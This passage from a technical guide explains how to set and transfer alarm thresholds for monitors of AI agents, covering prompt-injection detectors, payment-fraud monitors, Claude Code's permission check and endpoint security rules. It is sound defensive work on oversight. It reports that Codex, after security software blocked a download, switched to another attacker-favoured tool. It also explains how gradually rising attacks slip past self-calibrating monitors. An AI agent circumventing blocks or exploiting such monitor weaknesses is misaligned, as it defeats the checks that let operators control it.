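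Learning a baseline from live activity becomes impractical if the agent changes before enough runs accumulate. A team that updates its build-pipeline agent every two weeks but needs a month of activity to calibrate the alarm threshold will never have a current baseline. The team could update the agent less often, accept a higher false alarm rate so that calibration needs fewer runs, or show that runs from the previous version are similar enough to count.

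## When a threshold can be moved from one domain to another

A team that updates its agent every two weeks, or hasn't launched it yet, may prefer to reuse a threshold from another domain instead of learning a new one. Suppose the operator of the payments agent wants to launch a second agent, which reimburses employees' travel expenses. The payments monitor raises an alarm when a score exceeds 78, the fifth-highest of 1,000 harmless scores, which is enough to certify a false alarm rate below 1%. The expenses agent has no harmless runs yet.

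The operator could copy the score value and also raise an alarm for expense runs that score above 78. They could copy only the 1% target and look for the score that 1% of expense runs exceed. Or they could copy only the choice of monitor and calibrate it from scratch.

### Copying the target rate

The operator can copy the target rate once the new agent has done a few hundred runs, because this requires scores from the new agent but not labels. The rate may still be wrong for the new agent, because it was based on the old agent's costs and review hours.

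Some monitors adjust their own threshold to hold a target alarm rate, α. The threshold rises by η(1 − α) after each alarm and falls by ηα after each run without an alarm, where η is a step size. If alarms come more often than the target, the threshold rises until the alarm rate drops to α. The operator could therefore start the expenses monitor at 78 and let these updates adjust the threshold.

*The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) calculates what such a monitor misses. If all scores jump by δ points and stay there, the monitor produces about δ/η extra alarms and then returns to its target alarm rate. With η = 0.5, a jump of 10 points causes about 20 extra alarms. If scores instead climb by *c* points per run, the alarm rate rises by only *c*/η. At 0.0005 points per run, the alarm rate goes from 1% to 1.1%, which nobody would notice. At 5,000 runs a day, scores would climb the same 10 points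 in four days. The monitor adapts the same way whether the cause is a busy travel season or an attacker who is slowly increasing the size of fraudulent claims.

### The argument for copying a score value

Copying the threshold of 78 requires no data from the new agent, so the argument for it depends entirely on assumptions about how the two deployments compare.

| Premise | What happens if it is false |
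| --- | --- |
| The monitor is the same, including its prompt, input format and rule for combining scores | A score of 78 means something else, so both false alarms and misses can change |
| The alarm unit is the same | Longer units give more false alarms, and shorter ones can give more misses |
| Harmless runs exceed 78 no more often than before | Too many false alarms |
| Harmful runs exceed 78 about as often as before | Too many misses |
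| Costs, base rate and review hours are similar | The monitor works as before, but 78 is no longer a sensible choice |

The third premise is enough to preserve the false alarm certificate. If we have 95% confidence that at most 1% of harmless payment runs score above 78, and harmless expense runs score above 78 no more often, then the same limit holds for expense runs with the same confidence. The first two premises make the third more believable but don't guarantee it, because the same monitor can read the same kind of transcript and still give expense claims higher suspicion scores than bills.

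Whether a threshold can be moved depends only on the scores near and above it. Expense runs could average 20, compared with 30 for payments, and still cause more false alarms. If 3% of expense runs involve a small foreign hotel and the monitor always scores those at 85, above the threshold, the false alarm rate is at least 3%. An operator who compares average scores would conclude that moving the threshold was safe.

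Low scores can also mean that the monitor is missing harmful runs. Suppose it was trained on fewer examples of expense fraud and gives it 70, where it would give a fraudulent bill 90. If the threshold is between those scores, the monitor misses the expense fraud, even though its false alarm rate may look excellent. The operator therefore needs evidence from staged attacks or past incidents that harmful expense runs still exceed the threshold.

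A copied threshold can be wrong even if both error rates stay the same, because the costs may differ. In the earlier payments example, a full stop cost $50 and prevented a $5,000 loss, so it was justified at a likelihood ratio of about 100. If a fraudulent expense claim loses only $300 and a full stop still costs $50, the required ratio rises to 9,999 × 50/300, or about 1,670.

### How often copied thresholds keep false alarms low

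In Gao's AgentDojo test, the activation monitor's threshold failed to keep false alarms within a 10% limit, even though only the user's tasks changed between calibration and use. The threshold was the fifth-highest of 100 harmless scores, which certifies a false alarm rate below 8.9% for cases drawn the same way. On the new tasks, the monitor raised false alarms on 14 of 75 harmless cases, or 18.7%. The 95% confidence interval, 10.6% to 29.3%, is entirely above the limit.

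Each of those cases combined ten attempts at a task. When Gao recalibrated with one attempt per case, the monitor that reads only visible text had 3 false alarms in 34 cases (8.8%), and one that also used activations had 4 (11.8%). With ten attempts per case, both had 15 in 75 (20%). The counts are small and the analysis was done afterwards, but the results suggest that the mismatch was worse when each case combined ten attempts.

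Thresholds kept false alarms within the limit when calibration and test data came from the same collection. For refusal prediction, Gao measured a false-alarm rate of 8.7% against the 10% limit. Some of those test requests had also appeared in the training data, but the rate was 6.4% on the 762 that had not.

A threshold can become unreliable when request wording and record formats change, even if the kinds of task stay the same. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, tested DonkeyRail, a monitor meant to catch injected instructions that spread from one agent to the next. It compares an agent's reply with the records the agent has just read and raises an alarm if the texts overlap too much. Xiao calibrated it on 192 harmless email replies from each of two models, so that none exceeded the threshold. The test replies came from the same four kinds of task, such as quoting a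 message or reusing a template, but the request wording and record formats were new. The monitor flagged 15 of 192 replies (7.8%) from one model and 69 of 192 (35.9%) from the other.

The stricter, calibrated threshold also reduced the monitor's detections from 11 to one of the 19 replies that made two later agents follow the injected instructions. The monitor measures copying, and users often ask agents to copy things, so no threshold would have separated harmful copying from requested copying well.

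Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, tested threshold transfer on a larger scale, though they used short regulatory cases rather than agent runs. The cases came from twenty domains, such as data protection and healthcare. Their detector uses a model's activations to classify whether a case breaks a rule. With one threshold for all domains, the false alarm rate at 95% detection rose to between 77% and 94%, so they recalibrate the threshold for each domain. The detector's ranking of cases transferred much better. Its AUROC was 0.943 when they built it on other domains and 0.952 when they built it on the domain being tested.

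Training a monitor on every domain doesn't equalize the false alarm rates either. *DriftNet*, by Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026), reads an agent's logged tool calls and flags runs in which the agent obeyed an injection. They trained it on synthetic runs from five domains and used one threshold for all five. The false alarm rate was 0% on medical tasks, 0.5% on banking and email, 3.1% on coding and 3.9% on web browsing. Part of the input records whether the agent contacted anyone outside the user's known world, which happens constantly in ordinary browsing. Raising the threshold a little would hardly have helped, because 12 of the 14 false alarms scored above 0.99. With so few false alarms, the differences between domains are only rough estimates.

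A threshold can also transfer well. Arunkumar and colleagues calibrated their maintenance monitor on simulated machines with smoothly varying prediction errors, then ran it on machines whose operating conditions kept switching. Against a 5% target, it escalated 4.0% of clean readings on average and 6.1% in the worst repetition. The change was mild, since both fleets came from the same simulator and shared its model of wear. The guarantee did not cover this change, and the operator of a real fleet could not have known beforehand that it would be mild.

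### What fifteen detectors show about copying the choice

Liu tested whether detectors that do well on one benchmark also do well on another. The harmless inputs were the replayed tool outputs described earlier, from AgentDojo's simulated offices and bank and τ-bench's retailer and airline. The table shows six of the fifteen prompt-injection detectors. The false alarm rates use each detector's default threshold. The detection rates use a threshold that gives 1% false alarms on the same test data, which is more favorable than an operator could expect.

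| Detector | False alarms, AgentDojo | False alarms, τ-bench | Detection, AgentDojo | Detection, τ-bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 4.4% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% |

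All fifteen detectors ranked similarly by false alarm rate on AgentDojo and τ-bench. Kendall's τ, which measures agreement between two rankings, was 0.67, meaning that, ignoring ties, about five in six pairs of detectors were in the same order on both benchmarks. An operator who picked a detector with few false alarms on AgentDojo would probably have been satisfied with it on τ-bench.

The rates were much less stable. ProtectAI v2's more than doubled, Prismor's rose sevenfold and PIGuard's fell by nearly two thirds. So the benchmarks support choosing a detector for a new domain because it raises few alarms in the old one, but not expecting its alarm rate to stay the same.

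Ordinary text was a poor guide even for choosing a detector. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of educational web pages and 1.2% of business emails, so a team that tested it on those would have thought it raised very few alarms. Tool outputs are full of field names, brackets and terse confirmations, which look nothing like prose.

Detection rankings transferred poorly between benchmarks. Kendall's τ was 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks and 0.01, or almost no agreement, between AgentDojo and BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables and code with planted instructions. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA but 2.1% of those in AgentDojo.

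Liu traced this to the form of the training data. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 full BIPIA inputs. It also included many of the attack sentences used in the τ-bench test, but as short prompts instead of tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the tool outputs containing attack sentences from its training data and 55.8% of those containing new ones, so familiarity with the attack text didn't help. Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both agent benchmarks, had training inputs that looked like tool outputs. An operator choosing without local data should therefore check what the training inputs looked like.

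The comparison also shows that a single setting can break the "same monitor" premise. Sheltron accepts a label for the source of each text. It flagged 85.6% of harmless τ-bench outputs under the generic label "other", but only 4.4% under the label for tool results. Two teams running the same model with the same threshold could therefore have false-alarm rates that differ by a factor of nearly twenty.

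Both benchmarks are simulations, so the agreement on false alarms may be weaker for live agents. But an operator can repeat the false alarm part of the test on their own tools in an afternoon.

### Claude Code's permission check outside its home domain

Claude Code's automatic permission check is the clearest case of a threshold that now operates well outside the setting where its developers measured it. The rates given earlier, 0.4% false alarms and 17% misses, were measured on the work of Anthropic's own employees. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), the mode that uses this check has been the starting mode on every plan since version 2.1.283.

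Several parts of the check could behave differently at another company. Read-only tools and edits inside the project folder skip the classifier. For everything else, such as shell commands and web requests, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and decides whether the user authorized the action. By default it trusts only the code repository the user is working in. A company can add its own storage, domains and internal services to the trusted list, and one that hasn't will probably see more false alarms than Anthropic did.

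The miss rate could also vary between domains. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but treated weak evidence of consent as sufficient. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" hasn't asked the agent to overwrite the code's shared history. How often this happens depends on how loosely people phrase their requests, which surely differs between a team of specialists and a company full of new users.

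*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested the check on DevOps tasks (deploying and running software). Its 128 prompts made the user's aim clear but left the exact target, scope or risk unclear. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. The reported percentages imply that 111 of these were harmless and that the check blocked 22 of those, a false alarm rate of 19.8%. Among the 69 harmless actions that reached the classifier, the rate was 31.9%. The check also missed a much larger share of the dangerous actions than it did in Anthropic's data.

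The 19.8% false-alarm rate is about fifty times Anthropic's 0.4%, but the difficulty of the test could explain the whole gap, without any effect from moving to DevOps. Ji and colleagues built the test to be hard, and they describe the difference as one of workload, not a contradiction. Suppose 2% of everyday calls are as ambiguous as theirs and the other 98% never cause a false alarm. The overall rate would then be 0.02 × 19.8%, or about 0.4%, which is what Anthropic measured.

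To measure the effect of the domain separately, someone would have to run the check on ordinary DevOps requests in their real proportions. Until then, the two results suggest that a DevOps team's rate could be near 0.4% if its requests are mostly clear, and many times higher if its engineers habitually write vague requests like "fix the staging environment". The team can find out which case applies by looking at how its engineers phrase requests.

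The operator can tolerate this uncertainty because a mistaken block usually leads to only one retry. If every block ended the session, it would be unacceptable to copy the check to a domain where one in five harmless actions triggers it.

### Rules written for human attackers

The rules in endpoint security software, which blocks suspicious behavior on individual computers, have also been carried over to a new domain, though no one planned it. They describe what attackers do and ordinary users don't. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* examines seven days of data from Windows computers in June 2026, when rules of this kind fired on coding agents. Rules against stealing credentials accounted for 56.2% of the blocks, counted per machine, and rules against suspicious program execution for 28.8%. These figures aren't false alarm rates, because Sophos doesn't report how much agent activity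 raised no alarm.

In one example, an agent using a browser automation add-on ran a script that decrypted the browser's stored data. In another, OpenAI's Codex tried to download a Python installer from the official website using a Windows certificate tool that attackers often misuse for downloads. After the software blocked several attempts, the agent switched to a second tool that attackers often misuse in the same way. Trying one method after another used to distinguish a human intruder from a simple script, but coding agents now do it routinely.

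The third premise had failed, since harmless activity triggered the rules more often in the new domain than before. Whether to change a rule depends on why it worked. One rule, more than five years old, looks for an odd way of formatting text in commands, which is harmless in itself but which attackers use to hide what a command does. Suppose this formatting appears in 20% of attacks and 0.01% of ordinary users' sessions. The likelihood ratio is then 2,000. If the formatting also appears in 5% of harmless agent sessions, the ratio for agents is only 4, and the alarm is nearly useless. Sophos had already narrowed this rule.

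Decrypting stored passwords is dangerous whoever does it. An agent that does so for a harmless reason still leaves the passwords exposed to a later injected instruction, and an exemption for agents would let an attacker who hijacks one decrypt passwords without triggering the rule. Blocking the action also causes little disruption if the agent can ask its user to log in instead. Sophos concludes that some rules need adjusting for known harmless agents, while others should keep firing.

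If an operator inherits a rule from another domain and it detects a sign that usually accompanies harm, the operator needs to measure its false alarms in the new domain before anyone relies on it. If the rule detects an action that the agent should never take, the operator can keep it and treat the alarms as a reason to change what the agent does.

### Reweighting the old runs

If the new domain differs only in its mix of tasks, the operator can correct for that. The ordinary conformal calculation, as *RankShift* (2026) states it, compares a new score *X* with *n* harmless calibration scores:

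*p* = (1 + number of calibration scores at or above *X*) / (*n* + 1)

The monitor raises an alarm if *p* is at most the target α. This rule gives the average guarantee described earlier as long as new harmless runs are exchangeable with the old ones.

The weighted version gives each calibration run a weight *w*, which is the share of such runs in the new domain divided by their share in the old one. A run of a kind that is twice as common in the new domain counts double:

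*p* = (*w* of the new run + total *w* of calibration runs scoring at or above *X*) / (*w* of the new run + total *w* of all calibration runs)

With correct weights, the average guarantee holds again, provided that only the mix of cases has changed (covariate shift). Foreign refunds, for example, can be far more common in the new domain, but each must be as likely to score above 78 as it was in the old one.

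Suppose the 1,000 payment runs are 980 bills and 20 refunds, and in another department 40% of payments are refunds. Each refund then has a weight of 0.40/0.02 = 20, and each bill 0.60/0.98 ≈ 0.61. The weights add up to 1,000. With a 1% target, a new bill raises an alarm only if no old refund and at most 15 old bills scored at least as high.

A new refund can't raise an alarm, because even if it scores above every old run, *p* is 20/1,020, or 1.96%, which is above the 1% target. Refunds will be 40% of the work, but the operator has only 20 examples of them, so the method can't certify any threshold for refunds at 1%. The method would need 1,980 old runs with the same mix, including about 40 refunds. A common measure of how much information remains is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. By this measure, the 1,000 old runs carry about as much information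 as 120 runs from the new department.

Reweighting works only if every kind of harmless run in the new domain also occurs in the old one, a condition called overlap. If the old data contain no refunds, calculating the weight for refunds would require dividing by zero, and adding more data of other kinds doesn't help. Lack of overlap is usually the problem with a new agent. The payments log contains no hotel bookings, so the operator can't reweight it into a log of travel expenses.

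The weights may also be wrong. An operator who doesn't know the task shares can train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and convert its estimated odds into weights, but errors in those odds carry over into the false alarm rate. The correction also doesn't account for changes in how the agent behaves on the same tasks. When Leong gave GPT-4.1 a different memory tool, the tasks stayed the same but the sequence of tool calls changed, so weights based on the tasks would all have been 1.

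### Borrowing contamination estimates and harmful examples

Perini, Vercruyssen and Davis, in *Transferring the Contamination Factor between Anomaly Detection Domains by Shape Similarity*, propose a way to transfer a different number, the share of anomalies. Engineers have measured this share for one machine and want to estimate it for a related one. The method compares the shapes of the two machines' anomaly score distributions and needs no labels from the second machine. The operator then sets the threshold so that the estimated share of runs scores above it.

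This is reasonable for wind turbines of the same model, which fail for the same physical reasons. For agents, the share of harmful runs depends on who is attacking and what the agent can access. It differed greatly between Zhang's two collections of coding sessions. If only 1 run in 10,000 is harmful, harm also hardly changes the shape of the score distribution, so two logs can look alike even when one has ten times the share of harmful runs.

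Another line of research trains a new classifier on data from both domains. *Tight Rates in Supervised Outlier Transfer Learning* (2023) starts from the Neyman-Pearson problem of missing as few harmful cases as possible while keeping the false alarm rate at or below α. It examines when the best solution in one domain is also the best in another. *Transfer Neyman-Pearson Algorithm for Outlier Detection* (2025) builds on this work with a practical procedure that uses samples from both domains.

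*Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift* (2025) covers the case an agent operator is most likely to face, where harmless and harmful activity both change between domains. Its method performs at least as well as using local data alone, even if the old domain is irrelevant, and better if it is related. The operator therefore doesn't have to decide beforehand whether the domains are similar.

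However, the false alarm limit still depends on local harmless examples. The method's false alarm rate can exceed α by an amount of order 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of harmless examples from the new domain. This term is 0.1 for 100 examples and 0.01 for 10,000, though the exact excess also depends on constants that vary with the problem. The old domain mainly supplies examples of harm, which operators find hardest to collect. An operator with a few hundred local harmless runs and no local attacks could therefore benefit a great deal, but one with no local harmless runs gets no useful limit on false alarms.

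### Testing a copied threshold on a small local sample

A few dozen local runs can show that a copied threshold is wrong. Suppose the threshold is the highest of *m* harmless scores and the operator collects *n* harmless runs from the new domain. If nothing distinguishes the two groups, every ranking of the *m* + *n* scores is equally likely. At least *k* new runs exceed the threshold only if the top *k* scores all come from the new group, which has probability

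*n*/(*m* + *n*) × (*n* − 1)/(*m* + *n* − 1) × … (*k* factors)

In Xiao, calibration and testing each used 24 request templates, with eight replies per template, so the template is the independent unit. For the first model, the 15 flagged replies must have come from at least two templates. If the 48 templates were split at random, the chance that two would both land in the test set is 24/48 × 23/47, or about 24%, so the small calibration set could explain the result without any difference between the groups. For the second model, the 69 flagged replies must have come from at least nine templates. The chance that nine would all land in the test set is about 0.0008, so the new wording and formats almost certainly mattered.

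If the threshold is the *r*th-highest of *m* scores, the number of alarms in *n* new runs follows a beta-binomial distribution with parameters *n*, *r* and *m* − *r* + 1. This distribution accounts for chance in both where the threshold fell and which new runs the operator collected. In the AgentDojo test, *r* was 5, *m* was 100 and *n* was 75, so the expected number of false alarms was 75 × 5/101, or 3.7. Gao calculated the probability of 14 or more as 0.0017, so 75 runs were more than enough to reject the hypothesis that the new tasks were like the old ones.

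Suppose the operator plans to check the expenses agent's first 30 runs. The threshold of 78 was the fifth-highest of 1,000 scores. If expense runs resemble payment runs, the chance of two or more false alarms in 30 runs is about 1.1%, so two are enough to reject the transfer. Reviewers need to read only the runs that raised an alarm, to confirm they were harmless. They can skip the rest because excluding any harmful runs among them would only raise the false alarm rate.

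The test often fails to catch a threshold that is only moderately wrong.

| True false alarm rate for expenses | Chance of two or more false alarms in 30 runs |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 1% |
| 2% | 12% |
| 5% | 45% |
| 10% | 82% |
| 20% | 99% |

A monitor with a 5% false alarm rate, five times the 1% limit, would pass the 30-run test more than half the time. Even if none of the 30 runs raises an alarm and reviewers confirm that all were harmless, the 95% upper confidence limit on the false alarm rate is 9.5%. Confirming the 1% limit at the same confidence level takes 299 harmless runs with no alarm, as many as certifying a threshold with no earlier data. Data from the old domain reduce that number only if the operator assumes that the two domains are alike, which is what they are trying to test.

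The operator should fix the number of runs in advance. If they keep adding runs and reject the threshold at the second false alarm, they will eventually reject even a good threshold. The runs should also vary, because 30 taxi receipts from the same week are closer to one observation than to 30.

A similar test works for misses. If the monitor caught 80% of staged attacks on the payments agent, the operator can stage 20 comparable attacks on the expenses agent. If the detection rate were still 80%, the probability of catching eight or fewer would be about 0.0001. As with false alarms, a good result on so few attacks is much less informative than a bad one.

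### When to accept a copied threshold

A copied threshold is often better than a guess as a provisional setting. The operator should first check that the monitor's version, prompt, input format and alarm unit are identical, which requires no data. They also need a reason to think that harmless runs won't score higher in the new domain, such as results from replaying the new agent's ordinary tool calls. The response to an alarm should be easy to carry out and reverse. A retry or a short hold works if reviewers can handle several times the expected number of alarms. The copied threshold also needs an end date, such as the day the agent completes its 299th reviewed run.

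For the expenses agent, a threshold of 78 with a short hold meets these conditions if the replay goes well. With an automatic full stop, it probably doesn't, because a 10% false alarm rate would halt one harmless claim in ten. A threshold high enough to avoid that might miss the fraud, so the operator should require human approval for large payments until there is local data.

A lasting transfer needs much more evidence. Confirming the threshold on enough local runs amounts to calibrating it locally, so the operator might as well use those runs to find a better value. *KAISEN* (2026), which tested alarms for failing clinical risk models, also favors local calibration. At its middle setting, the monitor detected 40 of 48 artificial shifts in patient data and raised 27 false alarms. The paper recommends no default threshold and advises hospitals to fix a target false alarm rate, calibrate on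 their own patients and recalibrate when the patients change.

A vendor with many customers can sometimes justify a permanent default threshold without local data from each new customer. Calibration then treats each deployment, rather than each run, as one data point. Suppose the vendor has calibrated the same monitor separately for 19 companies' expenses agents, and a new customer is comparable to them. The new customer has a 1 in 20 chance of needing a higher threshold than all 19, so the vendor can use the highest of the 19 as a default and expect it to be too low for about 5% of new customers.

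This default would be higher than most customers need, so the vendor should use staged attacks to check that the monitor still detects enough. The 19 companies also have to be a fair sample of future customers, and early adopters often aren't. The default is valid only while the monitor and the agents stay the same, since a new model can change every customer's scores at once.

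## Worked calibrations for a browser agent, a payments agent and a build-pipeline agent

Three invented companies each launch an agent without a benign baseline. All three use the methods described so far, but they choose different alarm units and responses and revise their thresholds for different reasons. The table lists the main assumptions.

| Assumption | Browser agent | Payments agent | Build-pipeline agent |
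| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work per day | 100 runs of 20 pages | 2,000 payments | 400 runs |
| Limit | 1% of benign runs interrupted | 20 reviews a day | 20 false alarms a day |
| Base rate of harm | None assumed | 1 in 10,000 payments | None assumed |
| Detection rate | None assumed | 80% | None assumed |
| Time per review | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |

The scores, costs and outcomes in the three examples are invented too. Measured figures come with the name of the work that reported them.

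### The browser agent

The browser agent books travel and orders supplies for employees. A monitor scores each page from 0 to 100 for prompt injection. If a score passes the threshold, the agent pauses, shows the user the suspicious passage, and lets them decide whether to continue. A single flagged page interrupts the whole task, so the alarm unit is the run.

The company wants to interrupt at most 1% of benign runs. With 20 pages per run and independent false alarms, the false alarm rate can be at most about 0.05% per page. BrowseSafe-Guard, the small detector from BrowseSafe++, flagged 1.35% of clean HTML pages. At that rate, it would interrupt about 24% of 20-page runs.

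Certifying 1% per run takes 299 runs, which can be collected in three days, and it doesn't matter how the pages within a run depend on each other. Certifying 0.05% per page takes about 6,000 independent pages. The 299 runs contain 5,980 pages, but pages from the same run aren't independent, since an agent comparing flights may open a dozen with the same layout. To get 6,000 independent pages, the operator might have to take one page from each of 6,000 runs, which would take 60 days.

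Many harmless pages contain text that resembles an injection. Checkout pages ask for card details, security blogs quote real attacks, and some sites now publish instructions for AI agents. StepSecurity's *Baseline*, a documentation page for a build-security tool, ends by explaining how agents can query the site with an HTTP request that includes a question and the user's ultimate goal. This is an ordinary feature of the software that hosts the documentation, but a monitor could easily flag it because it tells agents to send information about the user to an outside server.

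Before launch, employees stage 59 varied tasks on live websites, with form submission disabled, and check that every run is harmless. The highest score is 82. With 82 as the starting threshold, the operator can certify a false-alarm rate of at most 5% for runs like the staged ones, or up to five false interruptions a day. The operator accepts this for the first week because each interruption takes the user about a minute.

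By Friday evening the log contains 500 live runs. Certifying the 1% limit with the second-highest harmless score requires 473 harmless runs, so the log is large enough.

To set the threshold, reviewers read the 500 runs from the highest score down until they have found two harmless ones. Suppose the top run, which scored 96, visited a hotel listing with hidden text asking for the guest's card number. The next two, which scored 91 and 88, visited a documentation page like StepSecurity's and a coupon site, and both were harmless. This review takes 45 minutes, and the operator then raises the threshold to 88. The certificate holds as long as no more than 27 of the 500 runs were harmful. On average, a threshold chosen this way interrupts about 0.4% of harmless runs, or two in a working week.

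If a user abandons a run after a false alarm, the operator should log it with a score of 100, because the pages the agent never reached could have scored higher than those it did reach. Adding one such run would raise the second-highest harmless score from 88 to 91.

To measure detection, the operator plants 20 injections on test pages. If only six score above 88, lowering the threshold would catch more but exceed the 1% limit. The operator then has to accept more interruptions or find a better monitor. The operator would also recalibrate if the agent began reading pages in another format, or if employees started using it for new kinds of tasks. If users click "continue" on real injections, the agent should discard flagged pages instead of asking, whatever the threshold is.

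### The payments agent

The second company's agent pays 2,000 supplier bills a day. The monitor scores each payment before the agent sends it, and reviewers can examine 20 a day. The alarm unit is the payment, because reviewers can hold each one separately and the log always records it. A session would be a less practical unit, since only 0.47% of the records of live AI-agent payments examined in *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) included a session identifier.

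At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the agent makes a harmful payment about once every five working days. The monitor detects 80% of them, or 0.16 a day. If the operator sets the threshold to produce 20 alarms a day, precision is 0.16/20, or 0.8%, which is about one harmful payment for every 125 alarms.

At this precision, the response to an alarm matters more than the exact threshold. Assume that a theft costs $5,000, a review costs $15 and delaying one payment costs $1. The agent makes 200 payments an hour, so stopping it for a 15-minute review delays 50 payments and brings the cost of a false alarm to $65. At 20 alarms a day, the agent would also be stopped for five hours, so ten hours of work would take 15. If only the flagged payment is held during the review, a false alarm costs $16.

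The operator can also hold only flagged payments that are large or go to a new payee, and let the other flagged payments through. This example assumes that the held payments make up half of the false alarms but 90% of the thefts the monitor detects.

| Response to an alarm | Daily cost of false alarms | Theft prevented per day | Net benefit per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop the agent | $1,290 | $800 | −$490 |
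| Hold the flagged payment | $317 | $800 | $483 |
| Hold it only if it is large or the payee is new | $159 | $720 | $561 |

Holding small payments to known suppliers would cost another $159 a day and prevent only $80 of theft. The company can often recover a mistaken payment to a known supplier as a credit on the next bill. Stopping the agent makes sense after a reviewer confirms a theft, because the planted instructions may still be in its inbox.

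### How well fraud checks work on agents' payments

The assumed 80% detection rate may be too high. Ogunsusi (2026), in *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity*, combined a fraud classifier with rules about what each agent was allowed to buy and how much it could spend. The system rejected or sent for review 1.03% of legitimate payments and 65% of fraudulent ones, and approved the rest. The fraudulent payments it approved tended to be small, so the ones it flagged made up 83% of the fraud by value.

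The rules worked much better than the classifier against some attacks. The system rejected every payment outside an agent's permitted scope, but it approved 27% of payments by compromised agents, which have valid credentials. A payments agent that obeys an injected instruction belongs with the compromised agents. All the data, including the attacks, were synthetic, so these rates may not hold for real payments.

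Fraud was also far more common in Ogunsusi's data than in the payments example. It made up about 0.58% of the original transactions, which puts the precision of escalations at roughly 27%. With the same error rates and a base rate of 1 in 10,000, precision would be 0.6%.

Srivastava and Paul's results are less encouraging. They work for Gordon AI, a company that makes payment tools for agents, and tested its detectors on 20 kinds of fraud in synthetic traffic based on real payment statistics. They set the thresholds using only clean traffic, with a review budget of 10% of sessions. On new traffic, the system flagged 6.5% of clean sessions, but it detected eight of the 20 kinds of fraud no better than chance.

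One of the eight was overcharging by a genuine seller. Honest purchases also sometimes cost more than quoted, by at least 15% in 14.6% of cases and by at least 45% in 4.8%. To stay within the review budget, the detector flagged only increases above 45%. The dishonest sellers added between 15% and 70%, and the detector flagged only 3% of them. Catching more would have required flagging many more honest price changes. Srivastava and Paul argue for using outside evidence instead, such as the seller's advertised prices.

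Failed payments also make harmless activity look suspicious. In Srivastava and Paul's data, about 20% of payments failed, agents retried 70% of those, and 65% of the retries paid twice. The duplicate-payment detector flagged 410 of 411 sessions with an accidental double payment, but it couldn't distinguish them from sessions where a seller deliberately provoked retries. Srivastava and Paul count flagging the accidental cases as a success, since the company loses money either way. The payments operator should record duplicates separately from thefts and false alarms, or precision will seem to improve whenever the bank's connection gets worse.

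At a 1% review budget, the system detected only 26% of fraud across all 20 kinds. If the payments monitor did no better, holding every flagged payment would lose about $60 a day, while holding only the large ones and those to new payees would still gain about $75 a day. This is a reason to prefer the narrower rule until the operator has measured the monitor's detection rate.

Reviewing single payments makes sense only if they are large enough. The median payment in the data behind Srivastava and Paul's benchmark was $0.007, so a $1 review cost 143 times as much as the payment. They calculate that the whole system breaks even at a median payment of around $0.05. For smaller payments, they recommend reviewing the agent after evidence has accumulated. The supplier bills in the example are far above the break-even point.

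Some banks avoid the problem by refusing agents. Royal Bank of Canada has decided to keep other companies' personal AI agents out of its online banking, according to PYMNTS's *RBC Blocks Third-Party Personal AI Agents Over Fraud Risks* (2026).

### Testing above and below the line

Banks already tune alarm thresholds on payments, mainly to detect money laundering, and call the threshold "the line". In below-the-line testing, investigators review a sample of transactions that fell just short of raising an alarm. If many are suspicious, the threshold is too high. In above-the-line testing, they review alarms from transactions that barely crossed the threshold. If almost none of these alarms were useful, the threshold is probably too low.

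Financial supervisors in several places encourage testing thresholds by raising and lowering them. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates advises institutions with larger transaction volumes to consider it. Its *Rule Definition and Pre-Implementation Testing* (2021) describes changing the thresholds in both directions in a test environment and measuring the output. Hong Kong's banking supervisor, the HKMA, reviewed how banks there set their thresholds and found no standard method, as reported in *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024). Banks commonly started from a percentile of past transactions, or a number of standard deviations above the mean, then adjusted the threshold by testing on both sides of it.

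The Hong Kong banks also divided customers into groups with separate thresholds, and poor grouping led to more false alarms and some unmonitored risks. This supports treating new payees separately. The banks reviewed their systems every 12 to 24 months, which is too slow for an agent that changes every few weeks. Some also did extra reviews after a surge in alerts or a product launch. An agent's operator could do the same after changing the model or adding a tool.

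The *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes agency, describes what happened when U.S. Bank ignored the results of below-the-line testing. The bank had capped the number of alerts from the six monitoring rules that produced the most, which allowed it to employ fewer investigators. In November 2011, its staff concluded from the tests that an average of 50% of the transactions sampled over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report. The bank kept the caps and stopped the testing. A later review of part of the period led to 1,528 late reports, covering more than $318 million. FinCEN set the penalty, which also covered other violations, at $185 million.

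U.S. Bank in effect set its thresholds from an alarm budget, as the payments operator does. A budget is unavoidable when the number of investigators is limited, but the bank kept its budget fixed after its own tests showed how much it was missing. If the payments operator finds frequent thefts just below the threshold, they should hire more reviewers or restrict the agent.

US rules are becoming less prescriptive. In April 2026, regulators withdrew a 2021 statement about managing the models that banks use against money laundering. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced replacement guidance that contains no enforceable standards and doesn't cover generative or agentic AI. The same month, FinCEN (2026) proposed judging banks' programs on effectiveness and allowing certain enforcement actions only for the most serious failures in carrying them out. The Federal Reserve published a matching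 proposal in July, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). These rules cover money laundering at banks, so a company that pays its own suppliers can use the test, but the rules don't set a standard for its agent.

### The payments agent's first month

To get a starting threshold, the operator replays a month of payments in a test copy of the system. They choose payments that are at least three months old because suppliers have had time to report any that never arrived. About 1% of these payments score above 74, so the operator sets the starting threshold at 74.

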